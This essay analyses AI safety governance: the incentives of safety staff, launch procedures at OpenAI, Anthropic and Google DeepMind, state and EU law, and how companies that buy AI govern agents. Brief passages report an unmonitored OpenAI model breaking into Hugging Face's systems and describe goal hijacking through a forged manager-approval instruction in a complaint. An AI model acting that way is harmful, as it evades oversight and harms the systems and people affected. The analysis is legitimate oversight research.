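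Surveys provide only a little evidence about company safety staff. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, but both drew on the whole field rather than on company teams. McLean found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. Seven of the 17 accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Companies also need biologists and security engineers for safety work, and many of them probably have no connection with the movement.

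Researchers who do come from the movement have an outside loyalty, as lawyers do, but the movement has no enforceable rules. Someone who joined a company to prevent a catastrophe and gradually stops objecting to risky launches may disappoint old friends but will not face a disciplinary hearing. But a researcher who thinks a product might kill everyone has a reason to object whether or not it is legal, whereas a lawyer who helps launch a dangerous but legal product has probably broken no bar rule.

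Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is an unusually open example. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and published his views on AI risk long before he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. A new general counsel would be very unlikely to publish anything similar about an employer.

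Carlsmith negotiated in advance the freedom to write what he likes on subjects other than his own work at Anthropic, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about that work. Others have had less freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Carlsmith also worries that working among people with a company's outlook may change his own.

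Safety researchers at different AI companies, nonprofits and funders are often friends, former colleagues or couples. News of a problem can therefore spread quickly, but the people who check a company's work may overlook the same problems as its staff. Several of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too insular.

Outside reviewers of AI companies may soon receive donations from those companies' employees. Anthropic's revised safety framework of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has observed that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Several other safety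 nonprofits have published no policy on gifts from employees of frontier companies.

### Shares and bargaining power

Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 shows how large employees' financial stake can be. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) puts their holdings at $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. That average is misleading because the earliest employees hold far more than the rest. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, so a typical holding was probably much closer to $10 million. Neither figure separates safety staff from other employees.

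The delay in the invented example would cost a company worth $1 trillion about 1% of its value. An employee with $10 million in its shares would lose $100,000 if the share price fell by the same proportion. Under the Basel Committee's guidance on pay, a bank's compliance officers would not face this kind of conflict. Many general counsels do face it, because they also hold shares in their employers. A company could remove the conflict for safety staff by paying them in cash.

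For now, the shares also tie people to the company. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that such pay leads some people to stay longer than they think they should.

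Anthropic, apparently aware of the problem, reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted answering that they would not be happy. The question may put off people who care mainly about money, but an interview answer is weak evidence of what someone will do years later with $10 million at stake.

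Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price. This reduces their personal gain from a launch, but a donor who hopes to pay for malaria nets or safety research still wants the shares to be worth a lot. One commenter on Carlsmith's announcement wanted a stricter remedy, in which he would take no shares at all. A counterargument in the comments was that a warning may be more believable when it costs the speaker money, though this helps only if the speaker does give the warning.

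People whom a company cannot easily replace, however, can annoy it with less risk. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff at AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. One technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown, and standout researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse and got him back. That board was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, so employees with this much power will not necessarily use it to make a company more cautious.

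Safety staff probably have less power than model builders to influence a company by threatening to leave. A company that loses its best model builders may lose its next product, but some executives may be relieved if a tester who keeps finding reasons for delay threatens to quit. Still, many safety researchers could do the builders' jobs, so a company will not want to drive them to a rival. By contrast, a company can fairly easily replace an individual lawyer, but no large company can do without a legal department. It could disband its alignment team and still sell its model in most countries.

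The Brookings commentary accepts that no single employee, even among the builders, may be able to stop a release, because the company's leaders control the budget. Collective pressure has had some success. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments. It also warns frontier staff that their influence may soon disappear, which could happen if AI models took over much of the research. A public resignation, such as the one Huamani (2026) describes in *Gambling with our lives*, uses up that influence in a single act.

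### Safety research as product development

Safety research often improves a company's model, whereas a legal opinion may allow the company to sell the model but does not make it better. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two answers from a model they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that predicts what people will like, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

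Alignment researchers wanted a way to make models follow human wishes that nobody could write down as exact rules. The method helped with that, and developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. It was also very good for business. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size, and it used the same training for ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours says the method has helped people control models but has arguably also sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the remaining dangers.

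Safety work and commercial work are hard to keep from overlapping, because customers and safety researchers both want a model to do what it is told. A method that stops an AI agent from deleting the wrong files makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but notes that experts disagree sharply about which research does. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too careful to avoid advancing AI capabilities, but grants that there are arguments on both sides.

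Lawyers sometimes come close to building a product too, as when they draft the terms of a mortgage, which is a contract that the bank sells. Product engineering is a better parallel, because the engineers who design a car's brakes protect pedestrians and also make it possible to sell a faster car. People don't regard brakes as a trick for selling cars, but they also wouldn't let the brake designers alone decide whether a car is safe enough.

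A company's spending on safety is hard to interpret because a company that doubles its alignment budget may be buying more protection for the public, a more obedient product, or both. It has an ordinary commercial reason to pay for research that customers will notice, but not for research that will most likely give it a reason to delay a launch. The same team may do both kinds of research and call both "safety". Researchers who want influence may also drift towards the work that helps sell the product, because the company then has more to lose if they leave.

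### The dispute over working inside AI companies

Some people who worry about AI conclude that safety researchers should not work for AI companies at all. Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that researchers trying to contain ever more complex models cannot catch up with the engineers scaling them. Ellen adds that these researchers develop methods that help the company build products, and can be reassigned or dismissed by managers. In Ellen's view, their presence also makes the company look responsible, which helps it market its models, lobby politicians and recruit idealistic engineers who will make the models more powerful.

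AI safety teams differ from ordinary risk functions in their effect on recruitment. A famous safety team may well help an AI company attract talented engineers who would have felt uneasy about joining a less careful company. A respected compliance department may reassure a bank's regulator, but it hardly helps the bank attract talented traders.

80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at these companies, replied to Ellen that working there can be the best career step for some people, even in roles outside safety. It argues in its guide that a person can reduce risk at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, because some jobs deal directly with the worst problems and offer access to models and computing power that outsiders lack. It also concedes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up the development of dangerous systems, and says that people should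 take great care before accepting one.

Another reply to Ellen is that refusing a job achieves little, because somebody less skilled and less worried will take it and the company will look just as responsible. 80,000 Hours distrusts this sort of reasoning when people use it to excuse harmful work. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries and rapid hiring suggest that good candidates are scarce. If so, however, a refusal deprives the company of good safety research as well as some of its respectability. Ellen answers that people should not consider the choice one person at a time. If career advisers stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would see that it might have to start restricting them.

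The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says that a researcher who makes an important discovery may be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company. Another post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, argues that research can backfire even when everyone is free to use it, because without regulation, cautious companies adopt the new safety measures and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. This seems plausible for measures that take time, such as months of extra testing. It is much less convincing for training on human feedback, which reckless companies also have good reason to use because it improves their products.

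Carlsmith's defence of joining relies on what a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as sharing evidence of danger from its own models with the public, setting an example in testing or supporting regulation. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but that working there could be right even if it did not. He is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic accepting crippling commercial losses. If he is right, safety staff can expect to win mainly when caution costs the company little.

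The evidence so far doesn't settle whom safety staff serve. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety framework influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. Defenders can see this as restraint spreading through the industry, while critics can reply that three companies now look more responsible but release models as fast as before. Asked about the safety movement's mistakes, some of McLean's interviewees named its support for the leading companies, and others named its advocacy of a pause in AI development.

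There is also a more modest case for working inside companies that hardly care about safety. In a company with 1,000 researchers, suppose ten seriously worry that a model might turn against its developers. They cannot stop a launch, but they could gather evidence of danger, monitor how the company uses its own models, and install safeguards that need so few resources that the company would find it easier to allow the work than to fire them. Without anyone to do this, even those safeguards might never be built, so the first ten people could matter far more than the next ten.

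Safety researchers who have worked in large companies doubt that it would be so easy. Almost any useful safeguard makes someone else's work harder, if only because the ten have to keep asking busy colleagues for information. They would also need computing power. They make up 1% of the staff, but an optimist might expect them to get 3% of the company's computing power, since some of what they want is obviously sensible. A sceptic might expect 0.3%, since the company values their work less than other research. Even 0.3% could support useful experiments, but ten researchers picked at random may lack the political skill to get the company to act on the results.

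If a company's first few safety staff matter most, researchers worried about AI risk should spread out and favour careless companies. Many have instead gathered at Anthropic, where one more adds less. Carlsmith accepts that this concentration is a real drawback, but he joined because he thought the job there suited him best.

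## Who can stop a launch, and where that power comes from

A chief executive can usually go ahead with a plan against a company lawyer's advice. But if the plan is illegal, a court can fine the company or order it to stop, and executives who ignored a clear warning can hardly claim they did not know. American securities rules also require a listed company's lawyers to report evidence of a serious violation to the general counsel or chief executive, and to take it to the board if they do not respond properly. The legal department's power therefore comes mainly from courts and regulators, so a chief executive cannot remove it by reorganising the department.

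Procurement and IT security staff rely more on controls inside the company. In many companies, the accounts department will not pay an invoice without a purchase order, which is a formal promise to buy something. A manager who wants to hire a cheap supplier with poor security has to satisfy procurement first, even if the manager disagrees. Engineers cannot install new software on a server until IT security gives them access. These controls work immediately, while a court may take years. But senior executives delegated them and can usually grant an exception or give the job to somebody else.

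A frontier AI company could easily give its safety team a control of this sort by setting up its release system so that nobody can offer a new model to customers until the head of safety approves it. That would stop a product manager in a hurry, but not a chief executive who can appoint a new head of safety. To hold out against the chief executive, safety staff would need the backing of someone the chief executive cannot replace.

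### From a test result to a decision

Suppose two weeks before a planned launch, testers find that a new model gives a novice much more help making a biological weapon than the previous model did. What happens next depends on the company.

At OpenAI, the result would go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group considers whether a model has reached a threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The group recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*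 (September 2026), because of the model's hacking ability.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and has more power than the advisory group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. If OpenAI's chief executive overrules the advisory group, the committee may still halt the release, and the chief executive cannot simply abolish that power because it is part of OpenAI's agreement with the two states.

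However, the committee's members don't work in the company day to day, so they depend on staff to tell them about a dangerous result in time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he calls the committee's role important and challenging, and thinks outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

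Anthropic gives more authority to one named official. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company's experts assess the danger and draft a Risk Report, which other staff check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and checks whether the work it requires gets enough resources. For the misalignment part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company included a review by Claude, the family of models under assessment.

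Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a launch may fall between two of them. If the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints board members, normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The trustees own no Anthropic shares, according to Anthropic (2026), so unlike most people at the company, they would not lose money from a delay.

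A Risk Report needs approval from both the Board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from other companies' models. An executive who argues that a rival will release the same thing next month therefore needs more approvals than one who argues that the company's safeguards are good enough. This is a sensible check on executives who overestimate a rival's plans, but it also gives them a reason to lead with the argument about safeguards even if the rival's plans are what persuaded them.

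The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so a lot depends on who the officer is. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. A bank following the Basel Committee's guidance could not make an equivalent appointment, because its head of compliance should not run a business line. But a founder can probably refuse a chief executive more safely than a hired compliance officer can.

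At Google DeepMind, committees can stop a launch. Under the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, testers check whether a model has reached an alert threshold, which is set low enough to leave time to react before the model becomes dangerous. Staff then write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and the company releases the model only if an internal governance body accepts it. A committee may include people with little to gain from the launch, but no single officer has to sign for the decision, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

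None of these procedures lets the testers themselves stop the launch in the example. Anthropic's officer comes closest, but only by sharing a decision with the chief executive. Leaders do sometimes choose to wait. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and said that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions show that leaders can stop a launch when they want to, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if only the safety staff wanted to stop one.

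### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company's leaders can also change what its framework requires of them. Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, OpenAI might release a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

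Anthropic changed a more basic promise. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, early versions of its policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with weaker ones that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the calculation about a rival release. The company also argues that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

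Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it clearly leads and no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies if an equally advanced rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this doesn't commit it to pause.

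The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some flexibility is hard to avoid when tests go out of date within months, but each time the company changes the policy, outsiders have to work out whether it has learned something or merely wants looser limits.

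Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the changes strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. The April revision gave the Trust the power to approve the outside experts who review Risk Reports, and to demand such a review. In July, the company stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the material was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

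The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic (2026) lists the company's shortcomings in its first year under the policy, including a round of tests finished three days late. An earlier revision of the policy then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The reason was respectable, since the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and the three-day delay probably did no harm. But Anthropic could extend the interval because it writes its own policy, whereas a bank that files its accounts late cannot change the deadline.

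### Comparing the frameworks with older industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) examines how much such frameworks commit companies to. It scores the frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each company gets a percentage score on every criterion, with the passages that support it and a suggested improvement.

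Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. On governance alone, it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. If so, governance at AI companies differs from governance in older industries mostly in degree. A company could close much of the gap by copying its competitors.

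The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes the Responsible Scaling Officer in some detail, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related job. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls under the evaluation's separate criteria for advising and challenging the people who decide. An advisory committee can combine the knowledge of biologists, security engineers and lawyers in a way that one officer cannot, but a chief executive can reject its advice because its approval is not required.

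The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could score well with an excellent document that everyone ignored, or badly because its careful habits were unwritten. Scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its document that scored 34%.

The evaluation's findings about wording may matter more than its percentages. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. To argue that the launch would break the company's rules, the testers in the example would need to find a rule specific enough to show a violation.

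### What internal auditors would add

In most large companies, internal auditors check whether staff follow the company's rules. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal audit in their frameworks. In 2024, Schuett was among the first to propose internal audit for frontier AI companies, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out what it might involve.

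Auditors could examine a company's tests of its models, for instance by asking whether a biology test reflects what a determined user could get out of the model. They could also examine the systems around the model, checking who can access it before release and whether anyone acts on alarms from monitoring software. Or they could examine how the company made its decisions, asking whether the right committee saw the biology result before the launch, whether anyone overruled its advice, and whether the company recorded the reasons.

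AI companies pay for some outside testing of their models and for ordinary IT security certification. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks how a company manages risk as a whole, or whether it complies with its safety framework. They also point out that outside testing mostly misses the period when a company's own staff use a model before its release.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. Better tests might have corrected that estimate. But an auditor could have noticed the gap without knowing anything about the model's abilities, by comparing a list of the company's models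 with a list of those being monitored.

Model audits are the most direct and the most expensive. They need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer because committees change more slowly than models. Frontier companies make a major release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit might miss about three. Gomez and colleagues favour some combination, with a head of audit inside the company and outside specialists for the technical work. The auditors could read the most sensitive material under special restrictions, such as only in a secure room.

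An audit of this kind would help a safety team more by informing the board than by blocking a launch. Auditors could tell the board that the chief executive had overruled the safety staff without giving a reason, which would make it harder for directors to say later that they hadn't been told. One of Schuett's own doubts is whether auditors would feel free to report this in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Anthropic has adopted part of the idea. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not of whether the resulting decisions were right.

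### Legal duties to follow a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, but the law doesn't require a risk officer, an audit department or any other specific role. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

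The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the invented example, waiting would cost ten thousand times that amount. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The publicity would probably hurt more than the fine, and a company that sells to banks and governments may not want a court to find that it broke its own safety rules.

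New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an AI office within the state department that supervises banks and insurers. The bill that the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have put safety staff in a position quite close to the lawyers'. The governor and legislature agreed to drop that ban.

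The European rules specify in more detail who does what. Developers of models with "systemic risk" can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the code's eighth commitment, a signatory must assign responsibility for managing severe risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, for checking that it is adequate, and for overseeing all of it, through the board or a similar body. The code suggests a chief risk officer for the monitoring and a head of internal audit for the checking, which roughly matches the three lines model. The person monitoring should not also run research or product development, so a chief science officer would be an awkward choice.

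Signatories also commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $100 billion could be fined $3 billion, which is less than the $10 billion cost of waiting but enough to worry a finance chief. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A safety team that can point to that possibility can argue much as a lawyer would.

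How much a safety team gains from these laws depends on what it has found. Suppose the testers discover that the company never ran a biology test promised in its legally required framework. The general counsel can tell the chief executive that launching without the test may break the law in California, and the team will probably get to run it. Now suppose the company ran the test, the result was alarming and the safety staff advised waiting, but the chief executive decided the safeguards were good enough. If the framework leaves that decision to the chief executive, the Californian authorities may have no violation to punish. European officials could question the chief executive's judgement, but they would need their own evidence and experts, and probably more than two weeks.

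OpenAI and Anthropic have also separated the frameworks that the law enforces from their better-known ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic similarly deals with legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

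There is a decent reason for this, since a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal would set modest ones. But it means that a safety researcher who finds the company breaking its best-known promises may not have found a legal violation. The Californian law does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that ignored its voluntary framework while claiming to follow it would still face legal risk.

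### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can enforce or criticise a decision only if they know what happened, and in late 2026 two companies began giving some of them inside access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the testing nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

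OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed with OpenAI on what it will examine. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

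These arrangements could correct a weakness in the procedures described so far, under which most of the people who know about an alarming result work for the company and often own its shares. A chief executive who expects METR to describe a decision in public has a reason to make one that will look sensible. The company can reasonably redact a recipe for a weapon or the details of its training methods without removing that incentive. But if it could also hide how far a model exceeded a threshold, readers could not tell whether the decision to launch was reckless.

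The timing of an outside review may matter as much as how much of it the public can read. If OpenAI asks for a delay and the assessors agree, their report may appear when millions of people are already using the model. Reviews of Risk Reports under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are separate from METR's new role, may also come too late. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days after that, so the comments may appear more than a month after the company's leaders have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. For now, it has promised a full review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, or when the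 Trust asks for one.

The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the outside assessors' power. American law gives examiners the right to see a bank's records, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot remove them. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them, and their main protection is that removing them would be embarrassing, especially for a company that had advertised their presence. A METR employee who thinks a launch is too dangerous can tell Anthropic's executives beforehand and the public afterwards, while a bank examiner with the same worry can ask the supervisory agency to order the bank to stop.

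## What happens when AI risk is handled as legal, procurement and IT work

A company that buys an AI product usually has no safety team and no on-site outside assessors. Its lawyers, procurement staff and IT security staff decide whether the product is safe to use. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu writes that this tends to start when a department asks for a tool to help it work faster, and the request soon becomes a question about privacy and security.

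### A bank buys an AI agent

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 complaints a week about small charges, and its complaints department wants an AI agent to handle them. The agent would read each customer's file, decide whether the bank owes a refund and, if so, send it. A software supplier offers such an agent for $600,000 a year.

The bank's lawyers start with the customers' data. The supplier's draft contract would let it keep the files and use them to improve its products. The lawyers strike this out because the customers never agreed to it. The draft also limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If the agent sent $3 million to the wrong people, the bank could lose $2.4 million, so the lawyers negotiate a limit of $5 million.

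They then learn that another department wants to use the agent to score loan applicants, which the EU's AI Act treats as a high-risk use. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, by a cybersecurity practitioner, points out that a company that puts a purchased system to a high-risk use takes on the heavier legal duties of a provider. The lawyers therefore restrict the agent to handling complaints.

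Procurement staff discover that the supplier rents the underlying model from a frontier AI company and could switch to a new model at any time. They get the supplier to promise 30 days' notice before any switch. They also ask for an outside audit of the supplier's security, and plan what the bank will do if the supplier goes out of business.

The supplier wants access to every customer file and to the bank's main payment system. IT security staff let the agent open a file only while that customer has an open complaint, and let it send at most $500, only to the customer's own account. The bank logs everything the agent does.

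The bank buys the agent after these checks, which remove some serious dangers, such as an agent that can reach every account. The checks also give the bank what Houlihan's *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice* recommends for each use of AI: a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence to support the approval.

The complaints department tells the agent to close complaints quickly and keep customers happy, and a small refund usually does both. But an unfamiliar $40 charge can be the first sign that a thief has the customer's card details. The clerks who used to do this work would have told the fraud team, but the agent refunds the $40 and closes the complaint. If 60 of the 2,000 weekly complaints are early signs of fraud and the agent closes 40 of them this way, then after ten weeks thieves will still have the card details of 400 customers.

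Nobody broke a rule. Every payment was under $500 and went to the right account, the agent opened only the files it was allowed to open, and the supplier kept to the contract. The lawyers could have asked for a term about spotting fraud, and IT security could have blocked refunds for unfamiliar charges, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

Companies have never had to rely on access rules alone to control behaviour. The practitioner notes that they used to rely largely on the threat of punishment to stop employees misusing legitimate access, but an AI agent has no job to lose. Clerks also know a lot about their work that nobody has written down, including what a strange charge may mean.

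A fairly simple test would have revealed the problem. The bank could have given the agent 1,000 old complaints, including 50 that turned out to involve fraud, and counted how many of the 50 it passed on. A bank may well have staff who can do this, because American supervisors have long expected banks to check the models they buy as well as the ones they build. Many other companies have nobody with that job. Someone also has to repeat the test for each new model, since 30 days' notice of a change is of little use if nobody tests the model in that time.

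IT security staff are better prepared for a deliberate attack. A dishonest customer might write a complaint that contains an instruction to the agent, such as a false statement that a manager has already approved a $480 refund. Security specialists call this goal hijacking and have published guides to preventing it. They are used to looking for attackers, but nobody was attacking the agent in the missed fraud case.

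### Where ordinary companies put AI governance

The bank is more likely to run such a test if someone responsible for AI considers it part of their job. The most detailed figures on who holds that responsibility come from the 2025 edition of IAPP's survey, which reached more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. It found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, and that half of AI governance professionals belonged to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Privacy departments and legal and compliance departments each had the main responsibility in 22% of organisations, followed by IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%.

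These departments tend to use the methods they already have. IAPP reports that organisations with a privacy programme often add questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. IBM, for example, adapted a system it had built to track privacy assessments. In the invented case, such a form would cover which customer data the agent reads and where the supplier stores it, but probably not what the agent does when its instructions reward closing complaints quickly.

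Poor understanding of AI seemed to be a bigger problem than lack of interest at the top. Of the respondents, 49% said that people did not understand AI and its underlying technologies, while only 10% reported a lack of board support. Where privacy or legal staff were in charge, about two-thirds of organisations had an AI governance budget below $100,000, which would barely pay for one experienced specialist.

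In an IAPP survey, 67% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act where privacy staff led AI governance, compared with 36% where IT led. IAPP suggests that privacy departments are better suited than IT to lead this work, but the figures measure confidence, not how often an organisation's AI harmed anyone. Privacy staff may be more confident because they know the law better, or IT staff less confident because they know more about what can go wrong.

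Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias, and said companies had no consistent model for AI governance yet. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports different results from a survey of security chiefs. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, 26% of security chiefs said they had the main responsibility for AI governance, more than named any other executive. The most common answer was the head of IT at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, at 38%, and a chief AI officer or head of AI at larger companies, at only 22%. Between 15% and 19% of security chiefs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable.

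A chief AI officer often has the job of getting the company to use more AI, so may not be the right person to ask about the refund agent. Other risk staff may be under similar pressure. LaLonde and Jones (2026) say in *Digital Risk Report 2026*, which draws partly on IAPP's newer survey, that companies increasingly want their risk staff to enable risk-taking as well as limit it, and are giving governance and compliance a lower priority.

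Separate departments may also be unable to deal with risks that cross their boundaries, as Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) warn in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. The missed fraud is one such risk. The lawyers knew the contract, IT security staff knew the permissions and the complaints department knew what it had told the agent to do, but the danger came from the combination of all three.

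### The case for safety staff in companies that use AI

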